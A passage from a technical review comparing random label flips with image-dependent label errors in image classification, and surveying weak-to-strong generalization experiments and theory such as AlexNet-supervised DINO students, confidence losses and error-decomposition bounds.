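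On the two-class tasks, rater labels gave lower accuracy than random flips in 28 of 30 comparisons. On PatchCamelyon, the difference grew with the noise. As noise rose from 10 to 23 percent, the accuracy of plain training fell from 82.6 to 81.6 percent with random flips and from 82.1 to 75.7 percent with rater labels. On Cats vs Dogs at 20 percent noise, plain training reached 88.8 percent with random flips and 85.4 percent with rater labels, but the two were less than a point apart at 9 and 29 percent noise.

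CIFAR-100 is the central counter-evidence to the view that systematic errors are worse. Rater labels gave higher accuracy in all 15 comparisons, and under plain training the difference was about 17 points at every noise rate:

- at 25 percent noise, 58.8 percent with rater labels and 42.3 percent with random flips
- at 38 percent noise, 51.1 and 34.4 percent
- at 43 percent noise, 46.7 and 29.9 percent.

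These gaps are many times larger than the reported standard deviations, which are at most 1.2 points.

Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Plain training did better with rater labels than with uniform noise at 11 percent noise (83.6 against 78.7 percent) and at 19 percent (78.4 against 72.9), but slightly worse at 48 percent (60.1 against 61.9). Co-Teaching did worse with rater labels at all three rates. Islam and colleagues later trained plain networks on the same rater labels and came within about three points of the plain-training accuracies, so the rater-label results seem reliable.

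### Labels from web searches

Jiang and colleagues compared random label flips with label errors from image searches on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 everyday classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. They trained an Inception-ResNet-v2, which is larger than the ResNet-50, both from scratch and after pretraining on ImageNet, at ten noise rates from 0 to 80 percent. The 2020 conference version of their paper has the full results.

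Networks generally classified more accurately with web labels than with random flips. With 40 percent noise and training from scratch, peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet was 64.5 percent with web labels and 56.9 percent with random flips. On Stanford Cars, the figures were 77.4 and 40.4 percent. The exception was the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet, whose peak accuracy was slightly higher with random flips, at 81.6 percent against 80.7 percent. By the end of training, however, its accuracy was higher with web labels, at 74.0 percent against 61.0 percent.

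These results are weaker evidence about hard images than they first appear to be. To add web noise, Jiang and colleagues replaced correctly labelled pictures with wrongly labelled ones from the web. Many of these web pictures belong to none of the dataset's classes. A search for "ladybug" returned flies and other insects that have no class in Mini-ImageNet. A fly labelled "ladybug" may blur what the network learns about ladybugs, but it does not train the network to mislabel any class in the test set. A random flip does, because it puts a wrong label on a picture of a listed class. This fits the finding by Rolnick and colleagues that mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-100 did about half as much harm to a CIFAR-10 classifier as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures.

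Some of the web errors resemble those a struggling labeller would make. Jiang and colleagues mention that a Honda Civic looks much like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front. The accuracies they report don't separate the effect of such errors from that of pictures that belong to none of the listed classes. To check whether it mattered that the web pictures came from a different source than the originals, they built the whole training set from web pictures. Accuracy still varied much less across noise rates than it did with randomly flipped labels.

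### Damage that better training can undo

Both groups also tested MentorMix, a method developed by Jiang and colleagues that favours images with small losses and trains on blends of two images and their labels. In the table, "image-dependent" means rater labels in the first five rows and web labels in the last four. The web rows give peak accuracy, and all accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset (classes) | Starting weights | Noise rate | Plain, image-dependent | Plain, random flips | MentorMix, image-dependent | MentorMix, random flips |
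|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (2) | not stated | 23% | 75.7 | 81.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Cats vs Dogs (2) | not stated | 29% | 82.0 | 82.7 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | not stated | 19% | 78.4 | 72.9 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | not stated | 48% | 60.1 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | not stated | 43% | 46.7 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100) | random | 40% | 64.5 | 56.9 | 66.0 | 70.4 |
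| Mini-ImageNet (100) | pretrained | 40% | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| Stanford Cars (196) | random | 40% | 77.4 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Stanford Cars (196) | pretrained | 40% | 82.2 | 69.3 | 87.4 | 81.9 |

Switching from plain training to MentorMix shifts the comparison in favour of random flips in every row of the table, though only barely on PatchCamelyon. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of rater labels shrinks from 16.8 points to 1.0. Random flips overtake rater labels on CIFAR-10 at 19 percent noise and on Mini-ImageNet when training from scratch. The table leaves out the lower noise rates of the two-class tasks, where the pattern is less clear.

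MentorMix gains so much on random flips because most of their damage comes from memorising individual wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, the correct label is still far more common than any single wrong label at 43 percent random noise, but a plain network with only a few hundred images per class memorises the wrong labels too. A method that limits memorisation recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Under plain training, image-dependent errors often do less damage than random flips, but the damage is harder to undo. When models were trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet with 40 percent noise, MentorMix added 13.5 points under random flips and 1.5 points under web labels. Jiang and colleagues concluded that web noise is less harmful but harder for robust methods to overcome. This distinction may reconcile the conflicting results on ten classes, because Chen and colleagues found that hard-image noise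 was worse at peak accuracy, before the model had memorised much.

### Why the results differ

The two-class tasks and CIFAR-100 gave opposite results. The number of classes could explain this, but so could the number of pictures per class, since datasets with more classes usually have fewer pictures of each. Gu and colleagues trained on about half of each dataset, so they had roughly 2,500 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and 250 for CIFAR-100. Stanford Cars has about 42. Under plain training from scratch with 40 percent noise, the advantage of image-dependent labels was largest on Stanford Cars, at 37 points. It was 7.6 points on Mini-ImageNet, which has 500 to 600 pictures per class. If memorisation causes most of the damage from random flips, the damage should be greatest when classes are small. Repeating the comparison on CIFAR-10 with only 250 pictures per class would help separate the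 two explanations.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues built three 20-class tasks of equal size from CIFAR-100. The easiest used one class from each of 20 broad groups, such as trees or vehicles. A harder one used 20 kinds of mammal, and the hardest used the 20 broad groups themselves as classes. With clean labels, a small network, MobileNet-v2, reached 79.9, 65.2 and 55.4 percent accuracy on the three tasks, respectively. As rater noise increased, accuracy fell fastest on the easiest task. The effect of rater errors on accuracy therefore depends on the task even when the number of classes is fixed, although a network that starts at 79.9 percent also has more accuracy to lose. The experiment had no matching datasets with randomly flipped labels, so it cannot show why rater labels did better on CIFAR-100.

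Gu and colleagues attribute that result to the kind of mistakes rater models make. When a rater model mislabels a mammal in CIFAR-100, it usually chooses another mammal, so the label still carries some correct information and disturbs only the boundaries between similar classes. A random flip might change the label to a vehicle. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because random flips also sharply reduce accuracy on Stanford Cars, where every wrong label is still a car. Plain training from scratch on that dataset fell from 90.5 percent accuracy with clean labels to 40.4 percent at 40 percent noise and 9.1 percent at 60 percent noise.

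In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Oyen and colleagues, flipping labels to the single most similar class did more damage than spreading the flips over five classes. Wrong labels from similar classes may help a network learn useful features, but if they all name the same class, they also bring that class closer to a majority of the labels on images from the true class.

Gu and colleagues argue that on two-class tasks, rater errors fall near the boundary between the classes and corrupt the information the network needs there. In the simulation by Oyen and colleagues, however, label flips far from any boundary did the most damage. The findings may differ because points near a boundary in the simulation are truly ambiguous, while a tissue image that confuses a rater model can still have a definite diagnosis.

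The majority condition for single images fits the PatchCamelyon results best. Random flips at 23 percent never overturn the majority, but rater models that agree on a wrong answer can overturn it for some kinds of image. That would explain why accuracy hardly changed under random flips but fell by more than six points under rater labels. The evidence is indirect because Gu and colleagues do not report how many images most raters mislabeled. Counting those images and checking whether the trained network fails on similar test images would test this explanation directly.

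Tuning may have widened the gap on two-class tasks. Gu and colleagues set aside a validation set with noisy labels for choosing training settings and leave the effect of its noise to future work. With random flips at these noise rates, tuning on noisy labels does no systematic harm because, apart from chance variation, the setting that agrees best with those labels is also the most accurate.

Tuning on validation labels from raters can reject the most accurate setting. Suppose the raters all mislabel the same 20 percent of images in a two-class task. A network that reproduces all their labels agrees with every validation label but has a clean accuracy of 80 percent. A network that gets half of the mislabeled images right has a clean accuracy of 90 percent but agrees with only 90 percent of the validation labels, so tuning would reject it. Real raters disagree more than this, which weakens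 the effect. This tuning can only make rater labels look worse, so it cannot explain their advantage on CIFAR-100.

Jiang and colleagues used accuracy on clean validation images to choose both the best settings and the best point in training. This helps models trained with random flips most, because their accuracy drops furthest after its peak. Someone with only noisy labels could not choose this way, and would probably see a larger advantage for web labels than the table shows.

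### Pretraining

A network pretrained on correctly labelled pictures already has useful features, so it relies less on the noisy labels. On Stanford Cars, where the effect was measured most clearly, pretraining raised accuracy by less than one point with clean labels. With 40 percent random flips it raised peak accuracy from 40.4 to 69.3 percent, and with 40 percent web labels from 77.4 to 82.2 percent. Here too, the better method recovered more accuracy under random flips than under web labels. At 80 percent noise, pretraining also gave a large gain under web labels, from 43.3 to 60.0 percent.

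The Mini-ImageNet results overstate what pretraining can do, because the dataset's 100 classes come from ImageNet and the pretrained network had already learned them from correct labels. Even so, with 80 percent random flips, its accuracy peaked at 76.1 percent and ended at 19.7 percent. With web labels at the same noise rate, it ended at 64.6 percent.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained architectures and found that ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy after training on noisy web labels (0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars). They found no such correlation when they trained the same architectures from scratch, so the better networks' advantage seems to come from their pretrained features.

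Gu and colleagues found a similar benefit for rater labels. On Cats vs Dogs and CIFAR-10, pretraining on ImageNet made three network designs more accurate than training from scratch did, and it generally slowed their loss of accuracy as the noise increased. Pretraining did not help on PatchCamelyon, and Gu and colleagues suggest this is because tissue images differ too much from the photographs in ImageNet. Pretraining thus protects against systematic errors when its features separate the images that confuse the labeller, but it may not do so on specialised images.

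### Adding a few clean labels

In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) compared two sources of noisy labels for CIFAR-10 when some clean labels were also available. One source was a network with 90 percent accuracy, and the other kept each correct label with 90 percent probability and otherwise drew a label at random. Since the draw could return the original label, only about 9 percent of the labels from the second source were wrong. A ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 learned features from the noisy labels, and a second model then used those features to learn from the clean ones.

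Robinson and colleagues measured how quickly test error fell as they added clean labels. If the error is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$ for $n$ clean labels, a larger $\gamma$ means the error falls faster. Without noisy labels, $\gamma$ was about 0.45. When the number of noisy labels grew with the square of $n$, $\gamma$ rose to 0.81 with random errors and 0.97 with the network's errors. Ten times as many clean labels would then divide the test error by about 6.5 and 9.3 respectively.

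This comparison is between slopes, and a steeper slope does not guarantee a lower error at any given $n$. It is still evidence against the idea that systematic errors are always more harmful than random ones. The theory in the same paper suggests a reason. It assumes that some set of features determines the noisy label exactly, with an added error term for departures. Such features exist for a trained network's labels, because those labels are a function of the image, but no features can predict a random flip. Because a systematic error is predictable, a model that sees a few clean labels can learn to correct it.

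Gu and colleagues found further support for this with a method that corrects labels before training. The method uses clean labels for 10 percent of the images and information about each rater, including which classes that rater tends to confuse. On CIFAR-10 with 48 percent rater noise, it raised accuracy to 73.4 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for plain training with the same clean labels. Combining the method with MentorMix raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, nearly the 78.9 percent that MentorMix reached on random flips without clean labels. The method requires a record of which rater gave each label and someone who can provide trustworthy labels for the hard images.

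### Medical images

Medical datasets have both natural label errors and uneven class sizes. Ma and colleagues published the broadest benchmark of such data in December 2025, covering ten methods, seven datasets and six kinds of imaging. They added symmetric and instance-dependent noise to four datasets and used the other three, which include chest X-rays, to test natural errors. Existing methods lost considerable accuracy under high noise and natural noise, and uneven class sizes impaired the methods that select training images.

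The benchmark cannot show whether natural errors are worse at equal noise rates, because the natural and artificial errors are in different datasets. Class sizes could account for part of the difference. Gu and colleagues varied the balance between the classes of PatchCamelyon and Cats vs Dogs without changing the number of images, and rater noise did more harm when the classes were more uneven. Ma and colleagues' instance-dependent noise is also not concentrated on hard images, so their results with it provide little evidence about errors that are.

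In *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (October 2026), Epa, Epa and colleagues take features from a frozen image model pretrained on ImageNet, compress them to eight numbers and pass these through a simulated quantum circuit. On six medical datasets with 30 and 50 percent symmetric noise, they claim a large accuracy advantage over many published methods. Under instance-dependent noise, they call their results only "competitive".

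Their explanation for the robustness predicts this difference. Random flips give similar images conflicting labels, and the circuit has difficulty fitting these isolated exceptions because it can compute only smooth functions. It can easily learn errors shared by a whole group of similar images, because those errors are also smooth. The comparisons with published methods do not equalise the pretrained features or the training budget. A fairer control changed only the circuit, replacing it with an ordinary layer. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, with 50 percent symmetric noise, the circuit reached 89.75 percent accuracy and the control 78.96 percent. Epa and colleagues do not claim that the advantage is specific to quantum circuits, since other smooth classifiers might do as well.

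### Accuracy, rankings and guarantees

Papers that criticise random flips often make three claims, and the evidence for each differs. One claim is that accuracy falls further under image-dependent noise than under random flips at the same rate. This holds for most of the two-class comparisons and for the peak accuracies reported by Chen and colleagues, but not for plain training on CIFAR-100 or, with a different kind of error, on Stanford Cars.

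The claim that benchmarks with random flips misjudge training methods has broader support. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the same method came first under both kinds of noise in only six of twelve pairs of datasets. Some of these changes in the top method are within the variation between runs, particularly on PatchCamelyon. The difference in the size of the improvement is more consistent. On CIFAR-10 at 19 percent noise, Co-Teaching gained 13.3 points over plain training with random flips and 3.2 points with rater labels. On rater labels made for ImageNet, none of the methods did significantly better than plain training.

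Rankings also changed under web labels. MentorNet weights images by their loss, while Mixup only blends them. On Stanford Cars with pretraining, MentorNet beat Mixup by 75.9 to 73.1 percent under random flips, averaged over the ten noise rates. Under web labels, Mixup won by 85.0 to 82.6 percent. A ranking measured under hard-image noise may not hold on natural errors either. Chen and colleagues compared their method SEAL with DMI, a robust loss based on information theory. SEAL led by 82.98 to 77.81 percent on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent hard-image noise, but DMI led by 72.27 to 70.63 percent on the natural errors of Clothing1M.

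Mathematical guarantees lapse when their assumptions fail, which needs no experiment to establish, but this reveals little about accuracy on a particular dataset. DMI's guarantee assumes class-conditional noise, which Clothing1M probably does not have, yet DMI still beat SEAL there. The guarantee for symmetric noise covers CIFAR-100 at 43 percent random flips, but it assumes unlimited data, and plain training with about 250 pictures per class reached only 29.9 percent accuracy.

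## What a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels

A network trained on another network's labels can end up less accurate than the labels. This happened in several of Gu and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, plain training on rater labels that were 57 percent correct gave a test accuracy of 46.7 percent. The student had little advantage in these runs, because it trained on about as many images as the raters had, and the raters had learned from clean labels. In weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, the student has usually learned a great deal about images or text before it trains on the supervisor's labels.

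### AlexNet as the supervisor

Burns and colleagues ran one such experiment with images in 2023. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on correct labels for ImageNet's thousand classes. The students were two newer networks pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. Burns and colleagues froze these networks and trained only a linear probe on each, a single layer that turns the network's features into class predictions. AlexNet labelled 40,000 images for training the probes, about 40 per class, and another 10,000 images served as the test set.

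| Student | Supervisor | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet. The ViT-B/8, a transformer that reads a picture in small patches, gained 7.6 points over AlexNet, so it must have correctly classified at least 17 percent of the test images that AlexNet got wrong. It gained more points than the ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of its gap, because its ceiling was 11.2 points higher than the ResNet-50's while its accuracy with AlexNet's labels was only 3.5 points higher.

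The experiment was meant to address a weakness of the main tests, which used language models. A language model's pretraining data may include human answers to similar questions, which could make the model's knowledge unusually easy to bring out. DINO networks are pretrained without class labels, so their gains cannot come from this kind of leakage.

Burns and colleagues do not report a run with 43.4 percent random flips, so the experiment does not show how much the structure of AlexNet's errors mattered. With only 40 images per class, random flips would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat too. The two PGRs are also hard to compare, because the ResNet-50 probe trained for 20 passes and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5, and longer training can make a student copy more of its supervisor's errors.

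### Later experiments with images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, tested a different training recipe on images and text, combining 100 linear layers instead of using one and changing the loss. In line with their theory, the student's loss fell below the supervisor's by an amount that closely matched the disagreement between the two models' predicted probabilities after training.

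*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested many more pairs of networks. In the runs below, the student learned only from the supervisor's predicted probabilities (distillation). The first four rows are for CIFAR-100 and the last is for ImageNet. The PGRs are calculated from the accuracies.

| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
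|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 | ResNet32×4 | 72.4% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 74% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ResNet32×4 | 74.4% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 70% |
| MobileNet-V2 | VGG13 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 80.4% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 80.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 62% |

Every student beat its supervisor, but none reached its own ceiling. Guo and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that their method surpasses fine-tuning strong models on whole datasets, but that result comes from runs in which the student also received the true labels. Even with true labels, adding predictions from a weak supervisor, MobileNet-V2, by ordinary distillation lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4 to 78.6 percent.

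These PGRs probably overstate how well a student learns from a weak supervisor. The experiments appear to follow the usual distillation set-up, in which the supervisor labels the images it was trained on. A network often reproduces the correct labels it was trained on, so the share of wrong labels may be far below the 28 percent suggested by ShuffleNet-V1's test accuracy. Burns and colleagues avoided this by having AlexNet label images outside its training set. Probabilities also give the student more information than single labels. If a supervisor gives a blurred image of a cat 0.50 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", its top label is wrong, but the student can still learn from the 0.45.

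In both sets of experiments, PGR is lowest where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is widest. Burns and colleagues found an exception on 22 text classification tasks, where PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew.

Damaged pictures are harder for this approach. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the same pairing of AlexNet and the DINO ResNet-50 produced negative PGRs for 11 of 19 corruption types. One possible reason is that damage pushes many classes towards the same wrong label, as it did in the benchmark of Islam and colleagues. A further experiment used several copies of AlexNet as supervisors, each with a newly trained final layer. RAVEN, which uses several supervisors, beat ordinary weak-to-strong training and, in most cases, the supervisors themselves.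 The copies shared all their earlier layers, so their mistakes probably overlapped a good deal, and more varied supervisors might help more.

*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses ResNet and ViT supervisors and a CLIP student. The images come from DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other depictions of the same kinds of object. Using CLIP brings back the leakage that the DINO experiment avoided, because CLIP learned from captions, which often name the object in the picture.

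### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of error structure by keeping label accuracy fixed and changing which examples were mislabeled. They ran these tests only on language tasks.

The first test used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that are correct or incorrect. A language model converted each question and answer into a long list of features. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first $k$ features. It trained on 10,000 examples and labelled 13,000 others. The student was the same kind of classifier with access to more features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones.

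With these labels, the student gained little. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random flips, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered nearly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, although the data did not mark which errors were random.

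The second test covered several two-class text tasks. Besides the labels of a real weak model, Burns and colleagues made five artificial sets with the same error rate by flipping the correct labels of

- random examples
- the longest texts
- the shortest texts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples that the ceiling model classified correctly with most confidence.

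PGR varied widely between these sets. Flipping the labels of the least confident examples is most similar to hard-image noise. The text-length flips depend on the instance but have little to do with difficulty, and a student can learn them from one simple feature.

In a third test, they kept the same labels but added a sentence to every example that stated the weak model's answer and asked the student for its own. The student could now reproduce the weak model's errors by reading that sentence, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Because the labels contained the same errors as before, this is the most direct evidence that the damage depends on how easily the student can predict those errors.

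Gu and colleagues ran part of such a test on images when they compared rater labels with random flips at equal noise rates, but they had no pretrained student known to be much stronger than the raters, and no errors that followed a simple visible feature. A fuller version could keep AlexNet and the DINO students and place the same number of wrong labels in turn on random images, the images AlexNet gets wrong, the images on which the ceiling model is least confident, and very dark images. Printing AlexNet's answer in the corner of each photograph would correspond to the added sentence. The text results suggest that random flips would do the least harm and printed answers would remove nearly all the gain, but a probe with 40 images per class might have more trouble with random flips than the text students did.

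### Copied errors and shared errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test cases on which student and supervisor give the same answer. In text classification, chess and predicting human preferences, ordinary training produced high agreement, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. They took this as a sign that the student imitates some of the supervisor's errors.

Two models can also share a wrong answer because the case is hard for both. Suppose a supervisor gets 30 percent of two-class test cases wrong. A strong model trained only on clean labels gets 10 percent wrong, all of them cases the supervisor also gets wrong. The two models then agree on 80 percent of the cases, ten points more than the supervisor's accuracy, even though the strong model was not trained on the supervisor's labels. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of copying unless one knows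 how often the models would agree without it.

More surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially where it was wrong, even though Burns and colleagues trained them all to match its labels. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. But the same difficulty applies here, because larger models also know more of the answers and would repeat fewer errors even if their tendency to copy stayed the same.

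A strong model trained on clean labels would provide the missing baseline. If it repeats a third of the supervisor's errors and the student repeats 60 percent, copying is the obvious explanation for the difference of about 27 percentage points. With a thousand image classes, researchers could also count how often the student and supervisor choose the same wrong class. Such a match is stronger evidence of copying than a shared error on a two-class task, where only one wrong answer is possible, though the two models would still sometimes agree because some classes look alike.

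The training curves are better evidence of copying. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the preference data often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student must have learned something general about how the supervisor errs. Difficulty cannot explain the fall, because hard cases do not become harder during training. Memorising individual wrong labels lowers accuracy late in training on randomly flipped image labels, but it cannot explain the fall here, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

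Students trained on a weak model's labels often generalised well for a while and then began to fit the mistakes. They fitted errors much sooner when those errors fell on the longest texts. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training.

Stopping training at the right moment would therefore help, but someone who has only the supervisor's labels cannot find that moment directly. On the text tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping where the student agreed best with held-out weak labels.

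More data does not solve the problem either. Random flips average out as the dataset grows, but Burns and colleagues point out that a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels should, with unlimited data, reproduce them perfectly, including the errors, and recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero). This assumes the student can represent everything the supervisor does.

### Attempts to reduce copying

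Several standard remedies for label noise barely helped students trained on weak models' labels. Burns and colleagues found that generalized cross-entropy, a robust loss, gave no gain over ordinary cross-entropy. It had also given little improvement on the hard-image noise of Chen and colleagues. Adding random flips to the weak labels made the students reproduce those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not improve their final performance. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, did not help significantly.

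They also tried a simple form of label selection, keeping only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 percent accurate but stopped helping at 70 to 80 percent. The supervisor's confidence usually tracked its accuracy, so the selection probably removed many errors. It also removed most of the harder examples, the same drawback that selection has under hard-image noise. All of these experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they don't rule the methods out.

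A loss that rewards the student for trusting itself worked much better on text. Let $f$ be the student's prediction, $f_w$ the supervisor's and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer. With CE for cross-entropy, the confidence loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

This is the same as training on a blend of the supervisor's and the student's answers, with weight $\alpha$ on the student's, much as DivideMix does. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.7, the student predicts that it is incorrect, and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target probability for that answer is $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, so the student learned the task from the supervisor before its own answers counted much.

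The confidence loss raised median PGR on the text tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on cases where the supervisor was wrong. When the gap between the two models was small, the loss sometimes lowered accuracy. Its benefit also depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. When the text included the supervisor's answer, average PGR with the confidence loss was only 4.6 percent.

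The effect on images was smaller. When Guo and colleagues used the confidence loss for the CIFAR-100 pairs without true labels, the results ranged from 0.1 points worse to 1.2 points better than ordinary distillation. The largest gain was for MobileNet-V2 and the ResNet-50, the pair with the widest gap, where PGR rose from 48 to 56 percent.

Their own method, AdaptConf, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta(x)$ for each image and added another 0.2 to 0.4 points. They intended the student to rely more on its own prediction when it is confident. Their published formula simplifies to

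$$\beta(x) = \frac{p_w}{p_s + p_w},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the student gives to its own top class and $p_w$ the probability that it gives to the supervisor's. A student that gives its own class 0.90 and the supervisor's class 0.05 would have a weight of 0.05 on its own answer. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the weight would be 0.47. So the formula as printed trusts the student least when it disagrees most confidently, the reverse of the stated aim. This may be a misprint that the code does not share, but it makes the reason for the small improvement uncertain.

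A student that copies its supervisor's errors can still learn useful features from the weak labels. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues reached 72 percent accuracy by training a linear probe on correct labels and 82 percent by fine-tuning the whole network on them. Fine-tuning the network on weak labels first and then training the probe on correct ones gave 78 percent, which was also noticeably higher than the accuracy after weak labels alone. The weak labels had apparently improved the features for the real task, although the final predictions still contained some of the supervisor's errors. This fits the experiments of Robinson and colleagues, where features learned from an imperfect network's labels made a small number of clean labels more effective.

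### Mistakes the student cannot fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives one explanation of why students correct errors in their supervisors' labels. Suppose AlexNet labels one photograph of a cat "dog" but labels most similar photographs "cat". A student that gives similar photographs the same label cannot reproduce the error without also mislabeling the similar ones. If it fits most of the labels, it will tend to label the first photograph correctly.

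Their theorem makes this precise for the examples of one class. Let $\alpha$ be the share of them that the supervisor mislabels, which has to be below one half. Let $c$ measure how closely the mislabelled examples mix with the correctly labelled ones: any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled examples that the student could get right, making up a share $p$ of them, must have neighbours among more than a share $cp$ of the mislabelled ones. If the student also gives every example the same answer as its neighbours, and does not disagree with the weak labels too often, then

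$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the weak labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $c = 0.9$ and 12 percent disagreement, the student's true error is at most 5 percent, a quarter of the supervisor's. Lang and colleagues also prove versions of this bound for students that usually but not always classify neighbouring inputs alike.

One test of the idea used film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student 4 percent, and the mixing measure was high, at 0.85. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student 35 percent, and the measure was 0.50. These are the worst results of five runs. A student whose features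 are word counts could reproduce the rule exactly, and would then be no more accurate than the rule.

Hard-image noise is a difficult case for this argument. If AlexNet labels nearly all blurred cats "dog", a blurred cat has few correctly labelled neighbours, so $c$ is small and the guarantee no longer holds. The limit on $\alpha$ is also a problem for the ImageNet experiment, because AlexNet was wrong on 43.4 percent of the images overall and probably on more than half in some classes.

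Burns and colleagues describe a weaker model's labeling errors as instance-dependent noise. Lang and colleagues question whether the term applies, since a weaker model always gives the same example the same label. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because the definition allows an example's label to be flipped with probability 0 or 1.

### The part of an error that the student inherits

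Li and Cai give an exact account for linear students and squared error. For example, suppose a student cannot tell blurred cats apart and must give them all the same score, and the right score is 1. If the supervisor gives half of them a score of 3 and the other half $-1$, its squared error is 4 on every picture, but its scores average 1 and the student learns the right answer. If the supervisor gives them all $-1$, its squared error is again 4, but the student learns $-1$ and makes the same error.

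In general, the supervisor's error $e$ splits into a part $Pe$ that the student's features can represent and a part $Qe$ that they cannot. If $A$ is the error that would remain after training on correct labels, then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert Qe\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2.$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. In the example where the supervisors' average squared error is 5 and the student's is either 3 or 6, the supervisors' error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and $A$ is 2. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is $2+1=3$, which is 2 lower than the supervisor's. If it inherits the larger part, its error is $2+4=6$, which is 1 higher.

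The formula explains the SciQ results fairly well, even though those experiments trained classifiers with a different loss. A student that can reproduce every supervisor label filters out none of the errors, whereas a linear classifier with limited features cannot represent most random flips. Adding features lowers $A$, but it can therefore also enlarge the part of the error that the student inherits.

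Most students are not pure projections of this kind, and they can sometimes get closer to the right answer from wrong labels than from correct ones. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label. If the right answer is 1, the student learns 0.5 from correct labels but 1 from a supervisor that wrongly answers 2, because the error in the label cancels the student's bias.

Li and Cai's simulations suggest that accuracy can be a poor guide when choosing a supervisor. The rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai built these supervisors artificially and leave open whether real ones behave the same way.

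Predictions on unlabelled data cannot show whether a student has lower error than its supervisor. Im and Grigas prove a similar limit for noisy labels alone. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs, supervisor answers and trained students, but different correct answers. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other.

These results assume squared error and one fixed linear learner, such as a linear layer on frozen features. They don't cover a network that changes its features as it trains, because the split between $Pe$ and $Qe$ then depends on the labels. The frozen DINO networks with linear probes are close to this setting, but such probes normally train with cross-entropy rather than squared error.

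Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend part of the argument to cross-entropy. On average over the data, and apart from an approximation error that they can make small, their students satisfy

$$\text{student's loss} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's loss} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_s \,\Vert\, f_w).$$

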